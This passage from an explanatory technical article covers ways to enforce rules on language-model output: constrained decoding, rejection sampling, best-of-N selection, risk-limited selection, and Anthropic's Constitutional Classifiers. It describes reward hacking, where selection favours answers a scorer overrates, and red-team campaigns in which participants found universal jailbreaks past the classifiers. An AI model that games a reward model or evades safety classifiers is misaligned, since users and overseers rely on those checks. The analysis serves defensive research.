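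Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion with the KL divergence. At each step, the masked distribution is the closest one to the model's own that obeys the rule, at a distance of log(1/Z). These distances add up over the answer. In the boot example, the total averages 0.9 × log 100, or about 4.1, whereas true conditioning moves the model only log(1/0.109), or about 2.2. Masking therefore moves the model almost twice as far as necessary over the whole answer, even though it makes the smallest possible change at each step.

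*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that the distortion is small when the model already gives most of its probability to valid continuations. A good prompt or suitable training therefore makes masking work better. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which valid continuations have little probability. If no word may exceed five characters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no natural way to continue.

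### Correcting the distortion with weights

Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so this is slow if the rule is an arbitrary program. Lipkin and colleagues propose adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which starts by drawing one token from the model's distribution and checking only that token. If it breaks the rule, the software removes it and draws again from the rest until a token passes. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

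The correction needs Z, which the software can't add up without checking every token. It estimates Z by continuing to draw until it has accepted a second token, which it uses for nothing else:

estimated Z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. After "Trail", the estimate is usually 0.005 and occasionally 0.5 or 1, but its average is exactly the true value, 0.01.

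The software generates several answers in parallel and gives each one a weight, which it multiplies by the estimated Z at every step. Along the way, it tends to drop low-weight answers and copy high-weight ones, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. At the end it picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Of 1,000 parallel answers, about 900 would begin with "Trail" and have a combined weight of 9, and about 100 would be "Summit" with a combined weight of 100. The Trailhead's share is 9/109, the same 8.3% that true conditioning gives.

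That takes many parallel answers, because weighting can't select an answer that the software never drew. With five answers, there is a 59% chance that all of them begin with "Trail", and the software would still output the Trailhead about 60% of the time. With 50, it would output the Trailhead about 10% of the time.

Lipkin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using five parallel answers.

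| Task | No constraint | Masking only | With weights | Seconds per example, masking and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.8% | 1.1 and 5.3 |
| JSON that fits a schema | 68.3% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 3.8 and 10.5 |
| Formal statement of a goal | 3.2% | 18.0% | 52.8% | 0.8 and 2.6 |
| Text that fits a pattern | 57.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.1 and 0.4 |

The weights helped in the first three tasks, where the token-by-token check could not detect every dead end. They did not help with pattern matching, where the check was exact, or with a fifth task, designing molecules. The guarantee of valid output depends on an exact check. In the JSON row, where the check was looser, only 78.1% of outputs were valid. For database queries, generating ten complete answers and discarding the invalid ones was about as accurate as the weighted method and took half as long.

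### How much masking improves validity

OpenAI published an early comparison in August 2024, using its own test of complicated JSON schemas. GPT-4 from June 2023, which relied on the prompt, matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to follow schemas, reached 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. The first gain came from both training and a change of model, so only the second isolates the effect of one method. That second gain still matters, because at 93% a million calls would produce 70,000 malformed replies.

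Small models gain more from constrained decoding. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (September 2026) tested five models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing calls to other software, and scored the form and content of each answer separately. The constrained content scores in the table are for XGrammar, one of two masking programs in the study.

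| Model | Valid form, no mask | Valid form, mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 14 tasks, each one is worth about seven points, so these gains come from one to three tasks per model. The individual failures are more informative than the averages. Two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the mask fixed this completely. But when a task required a web search followed by an email, Qwen3 0.6B always wrote only the search. The schema required at least one action, so the incomplete answer was valid. With the mask, the 1B Llama model wrote both actions and got full marks, although the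 body of its email was just the numbers one to five.

The delay from constrained decoding depends mostly on the software. Chavan found that XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. The other program, Outlines, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average and 19.5 seconds at worst, and slowed generation by 9–13% on four of the five models. A service can store the compiled schema, so users wait for compilation only on the first request. OpenAI said in 2024 that the first request took under 10 seconds with a typical schema and up to a minute with a complicated one.

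Masking also works for diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the accuracy of one such model, Dream-7B, fell from 63.9% to 22.3% on a function-calling test when the researchers switched from choosing the most probable tokens to sampling randomly. Most of the loss came from broken formatting. Constraints recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy across the tasks in the study, and every constrained output satisfied its rule.

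### Does masking make answers worse?

Output in a valid format is less useful if its content is wrong more often. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format, and researchers have since disagreed about whether blocking tokens causes the decline.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) argues against using a mask. Ray gave three models, each with under two billion parameters, simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In one setting the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other a mask enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

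| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer that software can use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid form but wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Ray's design compares two complete ways of getting JSON, using the same model and problems for both. It measures what a developer would see after switching the feature on, but it can't separate the effect of the mask from the effects of everything that comes with it. One likely factor is that an unconstrained model can write some working around its JSON, which the mask prevents.

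Nguyen and colleagues replied in October, in effect, that such comparisons change too much at once. They begin with a short proof that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the rule allows that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before it are held fixed. At each step, masking divides the answer's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never more than one.

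The distortion can still be severe, as the boot example shows. Masking raised the Trailhead from 0.9% to 90% and left the Summit at 10%, so neither valid answer lost probability. But suppose the Summit was the right recommendation. Without the mask, the model usually names an out-of-stock boot, which the shop's software can catch. The mask makes the model recommend the Trailhead 90% of the time, and nothing looks wrong because the Trailhead is a valid answer.

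Much of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't read it in the required format, while Ray's second row includes right answers in broken JSON. On Ray's arithmetic problems, the mask cut right answers in any form from 32.2% to 5.3%, but raised usable right answers from 3.3% to 5.3%. The mask therefore helps slightly if a developer's software rejects broken JSON, but it loses most of the right answers if a more lenient parser could have recovered them.

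Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open models with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Accuracy was generally as good or better with the mask. On school maths problems with answers in JSON, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.1% to 71.8%. Much of this gain came from making the output parseable, because they counted JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure, although many programs would accept it. Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger model, already wrote clean JSON and gained only 0.7 points.

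They also separated rules about format from rules that contain information about the answer. In a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, a format rule alone did not improve Llama 3 8B's accuracy when the model reasoned in ordinary text first. Adding the rule that the answer has exactly four letters raised accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the mask led it to write "oyaa" instead.

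A result that is harder to dismiss comes from Ray's test of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had a valid form both with only a prompt and with the mask, but the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all of the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

If a model's own output always fits the schema, an ideal mask has nothing to remove and can't change the accuracy. Something else must have differed between the two runs. The compiled grammar may have been stricter than the schema, for instance about spacing or field order. Ray found that another model's accuracy changed when a different program enforced the same schema. The proof concerns an ideal mask, so developers should measure accuracy with their real mask on and off before relying on it.

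In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared ordinary answers with answers to a prompt that specified a format, then added a mask to the same prompt to measure its separate effect. Averaged over six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Their scoring gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, which may account for some of the 1.6 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt specified a format.

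The one large exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose score on competition maths problems fell to 29.5% under a mask for XML, another data format, although it did fine with JSON. Under the XML mask, the model began filling the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for constrained JSON and little else.

The proof also fails if the grammar excludes the right answer. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) argues that constraints harm code generation when the programs a model tends to write, those the user needs and those the grammar allows don't match. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues describe a grammar for mathematical expressions that left out the rounding function. Models restricted to it couldn't write the correct formula and often cut off the decimals instead.

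### When the right answer is to do nothing

A grammar can also affect whether an agent acts at all. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean, each with a list of ten tools. Half of the requests had a suitable tool in the list, and the right answer to the rest was "None". The mask allowed the ten tool names and "None", so the models could always decline.

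Compared with free generation, the mask improved all three models' choice of tool by 10 to 63 points when a suitable one was available. But correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, and didn't clearly rise in any. The worst drop was from 65.0% to 35.5%, for the smallest model in English.

Feasible mass explains part of this. An unconstrained model can decline in many ways, but the mask removes all of them except "None" and redistributes their probability among the remaining tokens, most of which begin a tool name. In a follow-up analysis, the damage was unrelated to the amount of probability removed below about 48% and rose steeply above that.

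The study used a third condition, free generation that stopped after one line, because a grammar controls where an answer ends as well as which tokens it contains. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score on refusals by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free generation with and without the grammar would have shown a difference of half a point and missed both effects. Of the 698 refusals that the grammar corrected relative to the one-line condition, 545 had contained no readable answer without it, so the grammar mostly made output readable, with little sign that it improved decisions.

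### Reasoning first, constraining last

Researchers on both sides of the dispute recommend letting the model work out the answer in ordinary text and applying the mask only to the final version. Reddy and colleagues use one call to produce an unconstrained draft and a second to produce the constrained answer with the draft in its context. The draft makes the right tokens likely before the mask acts, so Z stays close to one and the mask causes little distortion.

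In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. When it had to begin with the JSON, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. When it wrote a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. On school maths problems, drafting raised a 1B model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%. The average score across six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

The second call adds time and expense, although a smaller model can often handle it. Nguyen and colleagues avoid it by switching on the mask partway through a single response. The model writes freely until it produces the marker that normally ends a reply, and the software then makes it add a constrained final answer, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. When an opening brace could also switch on the mask, it sometimes cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by more than 30%.

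In their October tests, Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning before producing a constrained JSON object with reasoning inside it. On the four-name puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned first and 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the scores were 92.8% and 88.9%.

Many current models reason in a hidden scratchpad before they reply, which has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that turning on this reasoning improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and made them worse in 11. Writing a free-form answer and reformatting it in a second call improved answers in 42 comparisons and made them worse in two.

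All of these methods leave the draft unconstrained. This is harmless for a rule about format, because the shop's software reads only the final object. But if the rule is about content, the draft may mention Norvik several times, so the software has to hide the draft from the customer.

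## Resampling and ranking complete answers

Constrained decoding works only if software can check an answer while the model is still writing it. Some rules can be checked only once the answer is complete, such as a rule that a program must pass its tests or that a story must end happily. Rejection sampling can enforce these rules by checking each complete answer and drawing another if it fails.

### Rejection sampling against an exact check

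If the shop searches every finished reply for "Norvik" and rejects any that contain it, the name can't reach a customer, whatever the prompt. This guarantee is as strong as the one a mask provides, and the check can be any program.

Rejection sampling also avoids the distortion that masking causes. Let Z be the pass rate, meaning the total probability of all the allowed answers. The system returns a particular allowed answer y if the model writes it on the first draw, or fails once and then writes it, and so on, which gives

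p(y | x) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y | x) / Z

Z is the same for every allowed answer, so the answers keep their original proportions. This gives the true conditional distribution, which masking did not produce in the boot example.

Resampling requires extra generation. With a pass rate of Z, the system needs 1/Z draws on average, which is about nine for the boots, where Z is 10.9%. A pass rate of 1% means an average of 100 draws and a pass rate of 50% means two, with the same guarantee in both cases. Some requests need many more draws than average. At a 1% pass rate, about one request in twenty needs 300 or more.

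A real service therefore limits the number of attempts and sends a stock reply if none of them passes. With a limit of 100 attempts and a pass rate of 1%, 37% of customers would get the stock reply. With a limit of ten and a pass rate of 50%, only 0.1% would. The guarantee still holds if the stock reply obeys the rule, but the service now over-refuses when it would otherwise have broken the rule. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes the model name Norvik almost every time can also run up the shop's bill, even though the attacker never sees the name.

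Vasileva found that models tend to repeat their failures on the same prompt, so the average pass rate is a poor guide to how many draws are needed to get a passing answer. If half of the prompts have a pass rate of 99% and the other half 1%, the average pass rate is 50%, but the average number of draws needed is about 50. At temperature zero, resampling is mostly pointless because the model will usually write the same failed answer again.

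### Why training alone can't match it

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, treat p(y | x)/Z as the ideal constrained distribution. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, log(1/Z), of any distribution that never breaks the rule. It also preserves the model's knowledge, because the relative probabilities of allowed answers don't change. If the model assigns 100 times more probability to a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America than to one saying Africa, and the rule allows both, the ratio stays at 100.

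Fine-tuning can't reach this distribution exactly because it never rules any token out. Kim and colleagues prove that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, can't reach it exactly in general either, even with a mask built in. Their proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture in computer science that some problems are far harder to solve than to check.

The proof uses logic puzzles. Each has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". Checking whether a proposed solution meets every condition is quick. But if P ≠ NP, no fast method can determine for every puzzle whether a solution exists.

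Suppose a model writes a puzzle followed by an arbitrary proposed solution, and a rule allows the text only if the solution is correct. The ideal distribution then contains only solvable puzzles. To reproduce it token by token, a model would have to give every unsolvable puzzle a probability of zero before writing any of the solution. Anyone could then test whether a puzzle has a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and checking whether the product is zero. Each step is fast, so this would be a fast way to decide whether a puzzle is solvable, which contradicts the conjecture.

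The theorem applies to all the standard architectures, but it is a worst-case result. It shows that the ideal is out of reach for some combination of model and rule, not necessarily one involving the Norvik rule. Kim and colleagues know of no way to reach the ideal even for a single banned word, though they don't prove that none exists. The difficulty is that a mask acts only when the banned word is about to appear. To avoid "malaria" while keeping the remaining answers in their natural proportions, a model has to become less likely to write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" in the first place.

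### Training first, then rejecting

If training can't enforce the rule and rejection sampling is expensive, the obvious thing is to use both. The method that Kim and colleagues propose, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the ideal distribution and then rejects whatever still fails. Let g be the ideal distribution, q the trained model, q′ its output after rejection, and Z(q) its pass rate. Then

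KL(g ‖ q) = KL(g ‖ q′) + log(1/Z(q))

The left side measures how far the trained model is from the ideal. The right side adds the distortion that remains in the final output to a term that grows as more answers are rejected. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the left side, which better training reduces. If the left side is 1, for example, the pass rate is at least 37%.

One experiment required Gemma-2B, a small open model, to write 30 tokens that included the string "amazing". Only 0.23% of its ordinary samples did, or one in 435. After training, the pass rate was 41.6%, so an acceptable text took 2.4 draws on average. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to continue a story that opened unhappily, and the last sentence had to score above 0.98 for joy on a sentiment classifier. Training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

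Training also requires samples, and the "amazing" experiment had a budget of 800,000 for it. Each later text needed about 430 fewer samples, so training made up for the samples it used after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation needed to update the weights. Training wouldn't be worthwhile for a rule that changes every week, or one that the model already follows 98% of the time.

Prompting raises the pass rate with much less computation. Kim and colleagues tried instructions such as one saying that the next sentence should contain "amazing". These raised the pass rate, but the accepted texts were less varied. The table compares three sets of accepted texts, and higher numbers mean that the texts in a set are more alike.

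| Source of the accepted texts | Overlap in word pairs | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone (the ideal) | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| Trained model | 0.342 | 0.372 |
| Prompted model | 0.438 | 0.488 |

The prompted model tended to use the word near the start and then write something generic. In the story task, it turned cheerful too abruptly. Both models are small and old, and a current model would presumably follow the instruction more naturally. The loss of variety matters less for answering a shop's customers than for generating fiction or test data. The study's most efficient approach used a prompt to produce the first batch of passing examples, then training from there.

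None of this corrects a bad definition, since resampling enforces only the check it is given.

### Learned scores and best-of-N

When no program can check a rule exactly, a reward model can score the answer, but the score has no natural pass mark. Best-of-N sampling avoids the need for a pass mark by comparing N answers to the same prompt and returning the highest-scoring one.

Two formulas describe the effect. The win rate is how often the selected answer scores higher than a single ordinary answer from the reference model, with ties counting as half:

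win rate ≤ N / (N + 1)

KL divergence from the reference model ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The best of N sampled answers has a win rate of N/(N + 1) against one more answer drawn the same way, because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the top score.

To derive the KL divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer is selected only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which equals log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. For the highest of N random ranks, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

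| N | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

Both derivations assume that no two answers tie and that the model never writes the same answer twice. Researchers often quoted the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long replies, but it can be far off when answers are short. If a model says yes or no with equal probability and the reward model scores yes higher, best-of-16 almost always returns yes. The KL divergence is then 0.69 and the win rate 75%, well below the 1.84 and 94.1% in the table.

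The win rate also uses the reward model as the judge, so a 94% win rate shows only that selection worked as designed. It would be 94% even if the reward model gave its highest scores to bad answers.

Best-of-N can't guarantee that a rule is followed, because it always returns one of its N answers, even if all of them break the rule. With an ideal reward model, which ranks every allowed answer above every violation, the system breaks the rule only when all N answers do. This happens with probability vᴺ, where v is the model's violation rate on the prompt. If v is 5%, best-of-4 reduces the rate to about six in a million. If v is 99%, best-of-4 still breaks the rule 96% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 85% of the time. Attackers will look for prompts with such high violation rates, and on those the system needs a way to reject all N answers.

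### Comparing selection and training at equal KL divergence

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both raise the score by moving the output away from the reference model, and almost any method can score higher by moving further. Researchers therefore plot win rate or average reward against KL divergence from the reference model and compare how much each method improves at the same divergence. They use divergence as a proxy for the loss of qualities the reward model doesn't measure, such as general knowledge and fluency, because a model is more likely to lose these the further it moves.

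In the examples that Beirami and colleagues work through, the best-of-N curve lies very close to that of the KL-regularised optimum, the best result that training with a KL penalty can reach. The usual formula overstates best-of-N's KL divergence, so earlier plots based on it, if anything, made the method look worse than it is.

These plots don't show how much computation each answer takes. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a system that keeps drawing until an answer's score reaches a threshold. If a share w of the reference model's answers reaches the threshold, the system needs 1/w draws on average, its win rate is 1 − w/2, and its KL divergence is log(1/w). With w = 0.4, it has the same 80% win rate as best-of-4. Best-of-4 looks better on a KL plot because its divergence is 0.64 compared with 0.92, but the threshold system needs only 2.5 draws on average instead of four.

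Best-of-16 sampling requires generating and scoring 16 answers for every request, although generating them in parallel can limit the delay. A model trained to the same KL divergence generates only one answer per request. Selection is probably the better choice for a thousand requests, but the extra computation probably makes training better for a billion.

KL divergence is also insensitive to rare violations. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its answers, removing every violation by rejection sampling gives a KL divergence from the original model of only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. On a typical plot, the original and filtered systems would be practically the same point.

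### Reward hacking

Selection, like training, can exploit a reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), because the top-scoring answer may be overrated. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but earns the top score, perhaps because of a confident tone or a long list of references. An ordinary draw produces such an answer 0.1% of the time, while best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Raising N usually improves the real quality of the selected answers at first, but past some value the reward model's errors make it worse.

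Huang and colleagues earlier concluded that best-of-N is suboptimal for this reason, and recommended a more complicated method. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measured success by the true win rate instead of the average true reward that Huang and colleagues had used, arguing that the size of a reward has little meaning because people train and test reward models by comparing pairs of answers.

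They define the scorer's error, ε, as roughly how often it picks the wrong one of two ordinary answers. They then bound how far best-of-N falls short of some better model that one would like to match. Leaving out constants, the bound has two parts:

shortfall ≤ N × ε × log(1/ε) + (a term that shrinks as N grows)

The term that shrinks as N grows is the risk that none of the N draws is as good as the better model's answers. The term that grows is reward hacking. It is proportional to N because best-of-N can make any answer at most N times more likely, so it can magnify the scorer's errors by at most a factor of N. With the best choice of N, no other method that only draws and scores answers can improve on best-of-N's worst-case result by more than a logarithmic factor.

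But somebody has to find the best N, and exceeding it does harm. Sriraman and Block remove that danger with a small change: the system draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by score, and returns one of those at random. If M is 16 and N is 1,600, it picks at random from the top 100. However large N is, no answer can become more than about M times as likely as it was without selection. In the example above, the bad answers make up 0.1% of the total and all of them land in the top sixteenth, so the system returns one about 1.6% of the time whether it draws 1,600 answers or a million. The scorer's errors still do some damage, in proportion to M, and M needs tuning just as N did.

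The choice of win rate as the measure matters for safety rules because a slightly clumsy answer and a catastrophic one each count as one lost comparison. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic examples involve rare answers with extreme rewards, and Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect the win rate. Giving them so little weight is reasonable for a writing assistant. But if one answer in 10,000 could kill somebody, the average true reward is closer to what a developer should care about, and the optimality result doesn't cover that average.

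### Moving the selection into training

To avoid the expense of generating N answers for every prompt, a developer can train a model to imitate the results of best-of-N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N and reinforcement learning are closely related. Ignoring ties, the best-of-N distribution is exactly the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning when the reward is log u, where u is the answer's rank among the reference model's answers. The KL penalty β is 1/(N − 1), so best-of-16 corresponds to β = 1/15.

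This reward depends only on the order of the scores, so the reward model's scale doesn't need to be meaningful. It also penalises bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. An answer's reward rises by 2.3 when it moves from the 1st percentile to the 10th, but by only 0.1 when it moves from the 90th to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make reward hacking less likely.

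BOND fine-tunes the model on winning answers while using reinforcement learning to make low-ranked answers less likely. Imitating best-of-N directly would take many samples when N is large, so the practical version repeatedly imitates best-of-2. A second round gives best-of-4, and four rounds give best-of-16. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND achieved a higher reward at the same KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

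The trained model writes one answer per request, but it is again an ordinary language model that assigns some probability to every answer. It has also learned the reward model's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

Some developers train a model and then use best-of-N on it, but normal training optimizes the quality of a single answer rather than the best of N. For example, one model's answers might always beat 70% of the reference model's, while another's beat 95% half of the time and 10% the other half. For a single answer, the first model is better, with an average of 70% against 52.5%. With best-of-4, the first stays at 70% and the second rises to about 90%, because at least one of its four answers will usually be a good one.

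Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that for any selection procedure, ordinary KL-regularised training gives the best model if the developer first transforms the reward in the right way. In practice, they replace each answer's raw score with the share of 100 reference answers to the same prompt that it beats. They then apply an exponential function that stretches the differences near the top, where best-of-N selects its answer. Under best-of-4, the win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best existing method on a helpfulness test, and up to 8% higher on summarising Reddit posts.

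The same idea works against an attacker who asks N times and keeps the worst answer. The function then stretches the differences among the worst answers, so training concentrates on them. This improved the win rate under worst-of-4 by up to 5% on a harmlessness test. The judge in all these tests was a larger model whose judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time, so a gain of a few points is suggestive at best.

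### Selection under a safety limit

A single reward has to combine helpfulness and safety, so a sufficiently helpful answer can win despite being dangerous. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, keep the two apart and put an explicit limit on risk. Their system adds a safe fallback, such as a polite refusal, to the list of candidate answers. It scores how much more helpful and how much riskier each candidate is than the fallback, and calls these M and Δ. It then chooses the probability π of returning each candidate so as to solve

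maximise the sum of πᵢ × Mᵢ, subject to the sum of πᵢ × Δᵢ ≤ T

where T is the extra risk that the developer will accept on one prompt. This is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly, and it needs no access to the model's weights.

The limit applies to the expected risk, not to each answer. Suppose T is 2, and the candidates are a careful answer with helpfulness 3 and risk 1, and a bold one with helpfulness 5 and risk 4. A filter that removes answers with risk above 2 would always return the careful answer. The linear program returns the bold one a third of the time, because that brings the average risk to exactly 2. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh regard this flexibility as the method's main advantage, but it is hard to agree if the bold answer hurts somebody.

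The method's flexibility helped in tests on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each request had 16 ready-made answers, scored by Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. The method chose an answer that human raters had marked as safe for 419 requests, compared with 338 for the best fixed threshold. A system that refused everything would have scored 440, so the result means little without a check for over-refusal. On ordinary requests, the method did about as well as its competitors.

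The guarantee assumes that the scorer's risk scores are always within a known distance ε of the true risk. If so, lowering the limit from T to T − 2ε keeps the true expected risk below T. The factor of two is needed because the scores of both the candidate and the fallback may be wrong. But nobody knows ε for a learned scorer. A scorer that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one strange answer, and selection tends to favour such answers. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh found that when the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored its own candidates, the method complied with unsafe requests 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative.

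A looser kind of limit applies to average harm across all requests, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by reward minus λ times a harm score, and uses a small set of sample prompts to find the λ that brings average harm down to the limit. The theory requires two fixed scoring models whose scores stay within known bounds. The calibration may be off if real users' requests differ from the sample prompts.

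Combined with best-of-N, this gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any runtime method in tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at least when separate reward and harm models scored the answers. When GPT-4o-mini scored them instead, changing λ made almost no difference. Safe RLHF, which trains the same kind of limit into the weights, gave the best balance overall under both scoring methods.

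## Classifiers that check an answer before it is delivered

Rejection sampling can enforce any rule that a program can check, but no simple program can check a rule such as "no help with chemical weapons." A keyword filter could block a history of the First World War for mentioning mustard gas and miss dangerous instructions that never name it. Whether an answer breaks the rule depends on its meaning and how much practical detail it gives, which software can only estimate with another trained model.

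An output classifier is a model that scores how likely an answer is to break a rule. Ordinary code then blocks any answer that scores above a threshold. The code always applies the threshold, so no prompt can get a high-scoring answer through. But the score is a prediction and can be wrong, so an attacker can still get a harmful answer through by finding one that scores low.

### Training a judge from written rules

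Anthropic has documented its Constitutional Classifiers system in unusual detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They start from a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow, which is separate from Claude's own constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. Without the allowed categories, a classifier might learn to block chemistry in general.

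A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and a model generates new attacks. The training set also includes harmless conversations from contractors. When a new threat appears, developers can add a category and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

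The first generation uses two classifiers. An input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer while the model writes it, because users expect to see a reply appear as it is written. After each token t, it estimates the probability sₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. If τ is the threshold, the whole answer gets through only if

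max(s₁, s₂, s₃, …) ≤ τ

One high score anywhere stops the reply, so a long answer has more chances to set off a false alarm. The user keeps any text that has already appeared, so the classifier has to react early. In one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Those extra tokens were enough to make one attack look like a complete success until Sharma and colleagues found the error.

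A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that stopped the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

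### The first generation under attack

Two versions of the system produced the 2025 results, and it is easy to credit one with the other's numbers.

Anthropic had human attackers test a prototype guarded by classifiers for two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and the central estimate is 4,720. None of their 113 reported attacks got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

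The improved version had smaller classifiers, a much longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the research, reports that in a test on 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, adding the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. The rule in this test covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at about 1.74% when the same methods covered the prototype's wider range of weapons.

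In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make the improved system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

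The conditions helped the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them on a live service. But real attackers may have far longer than a week.

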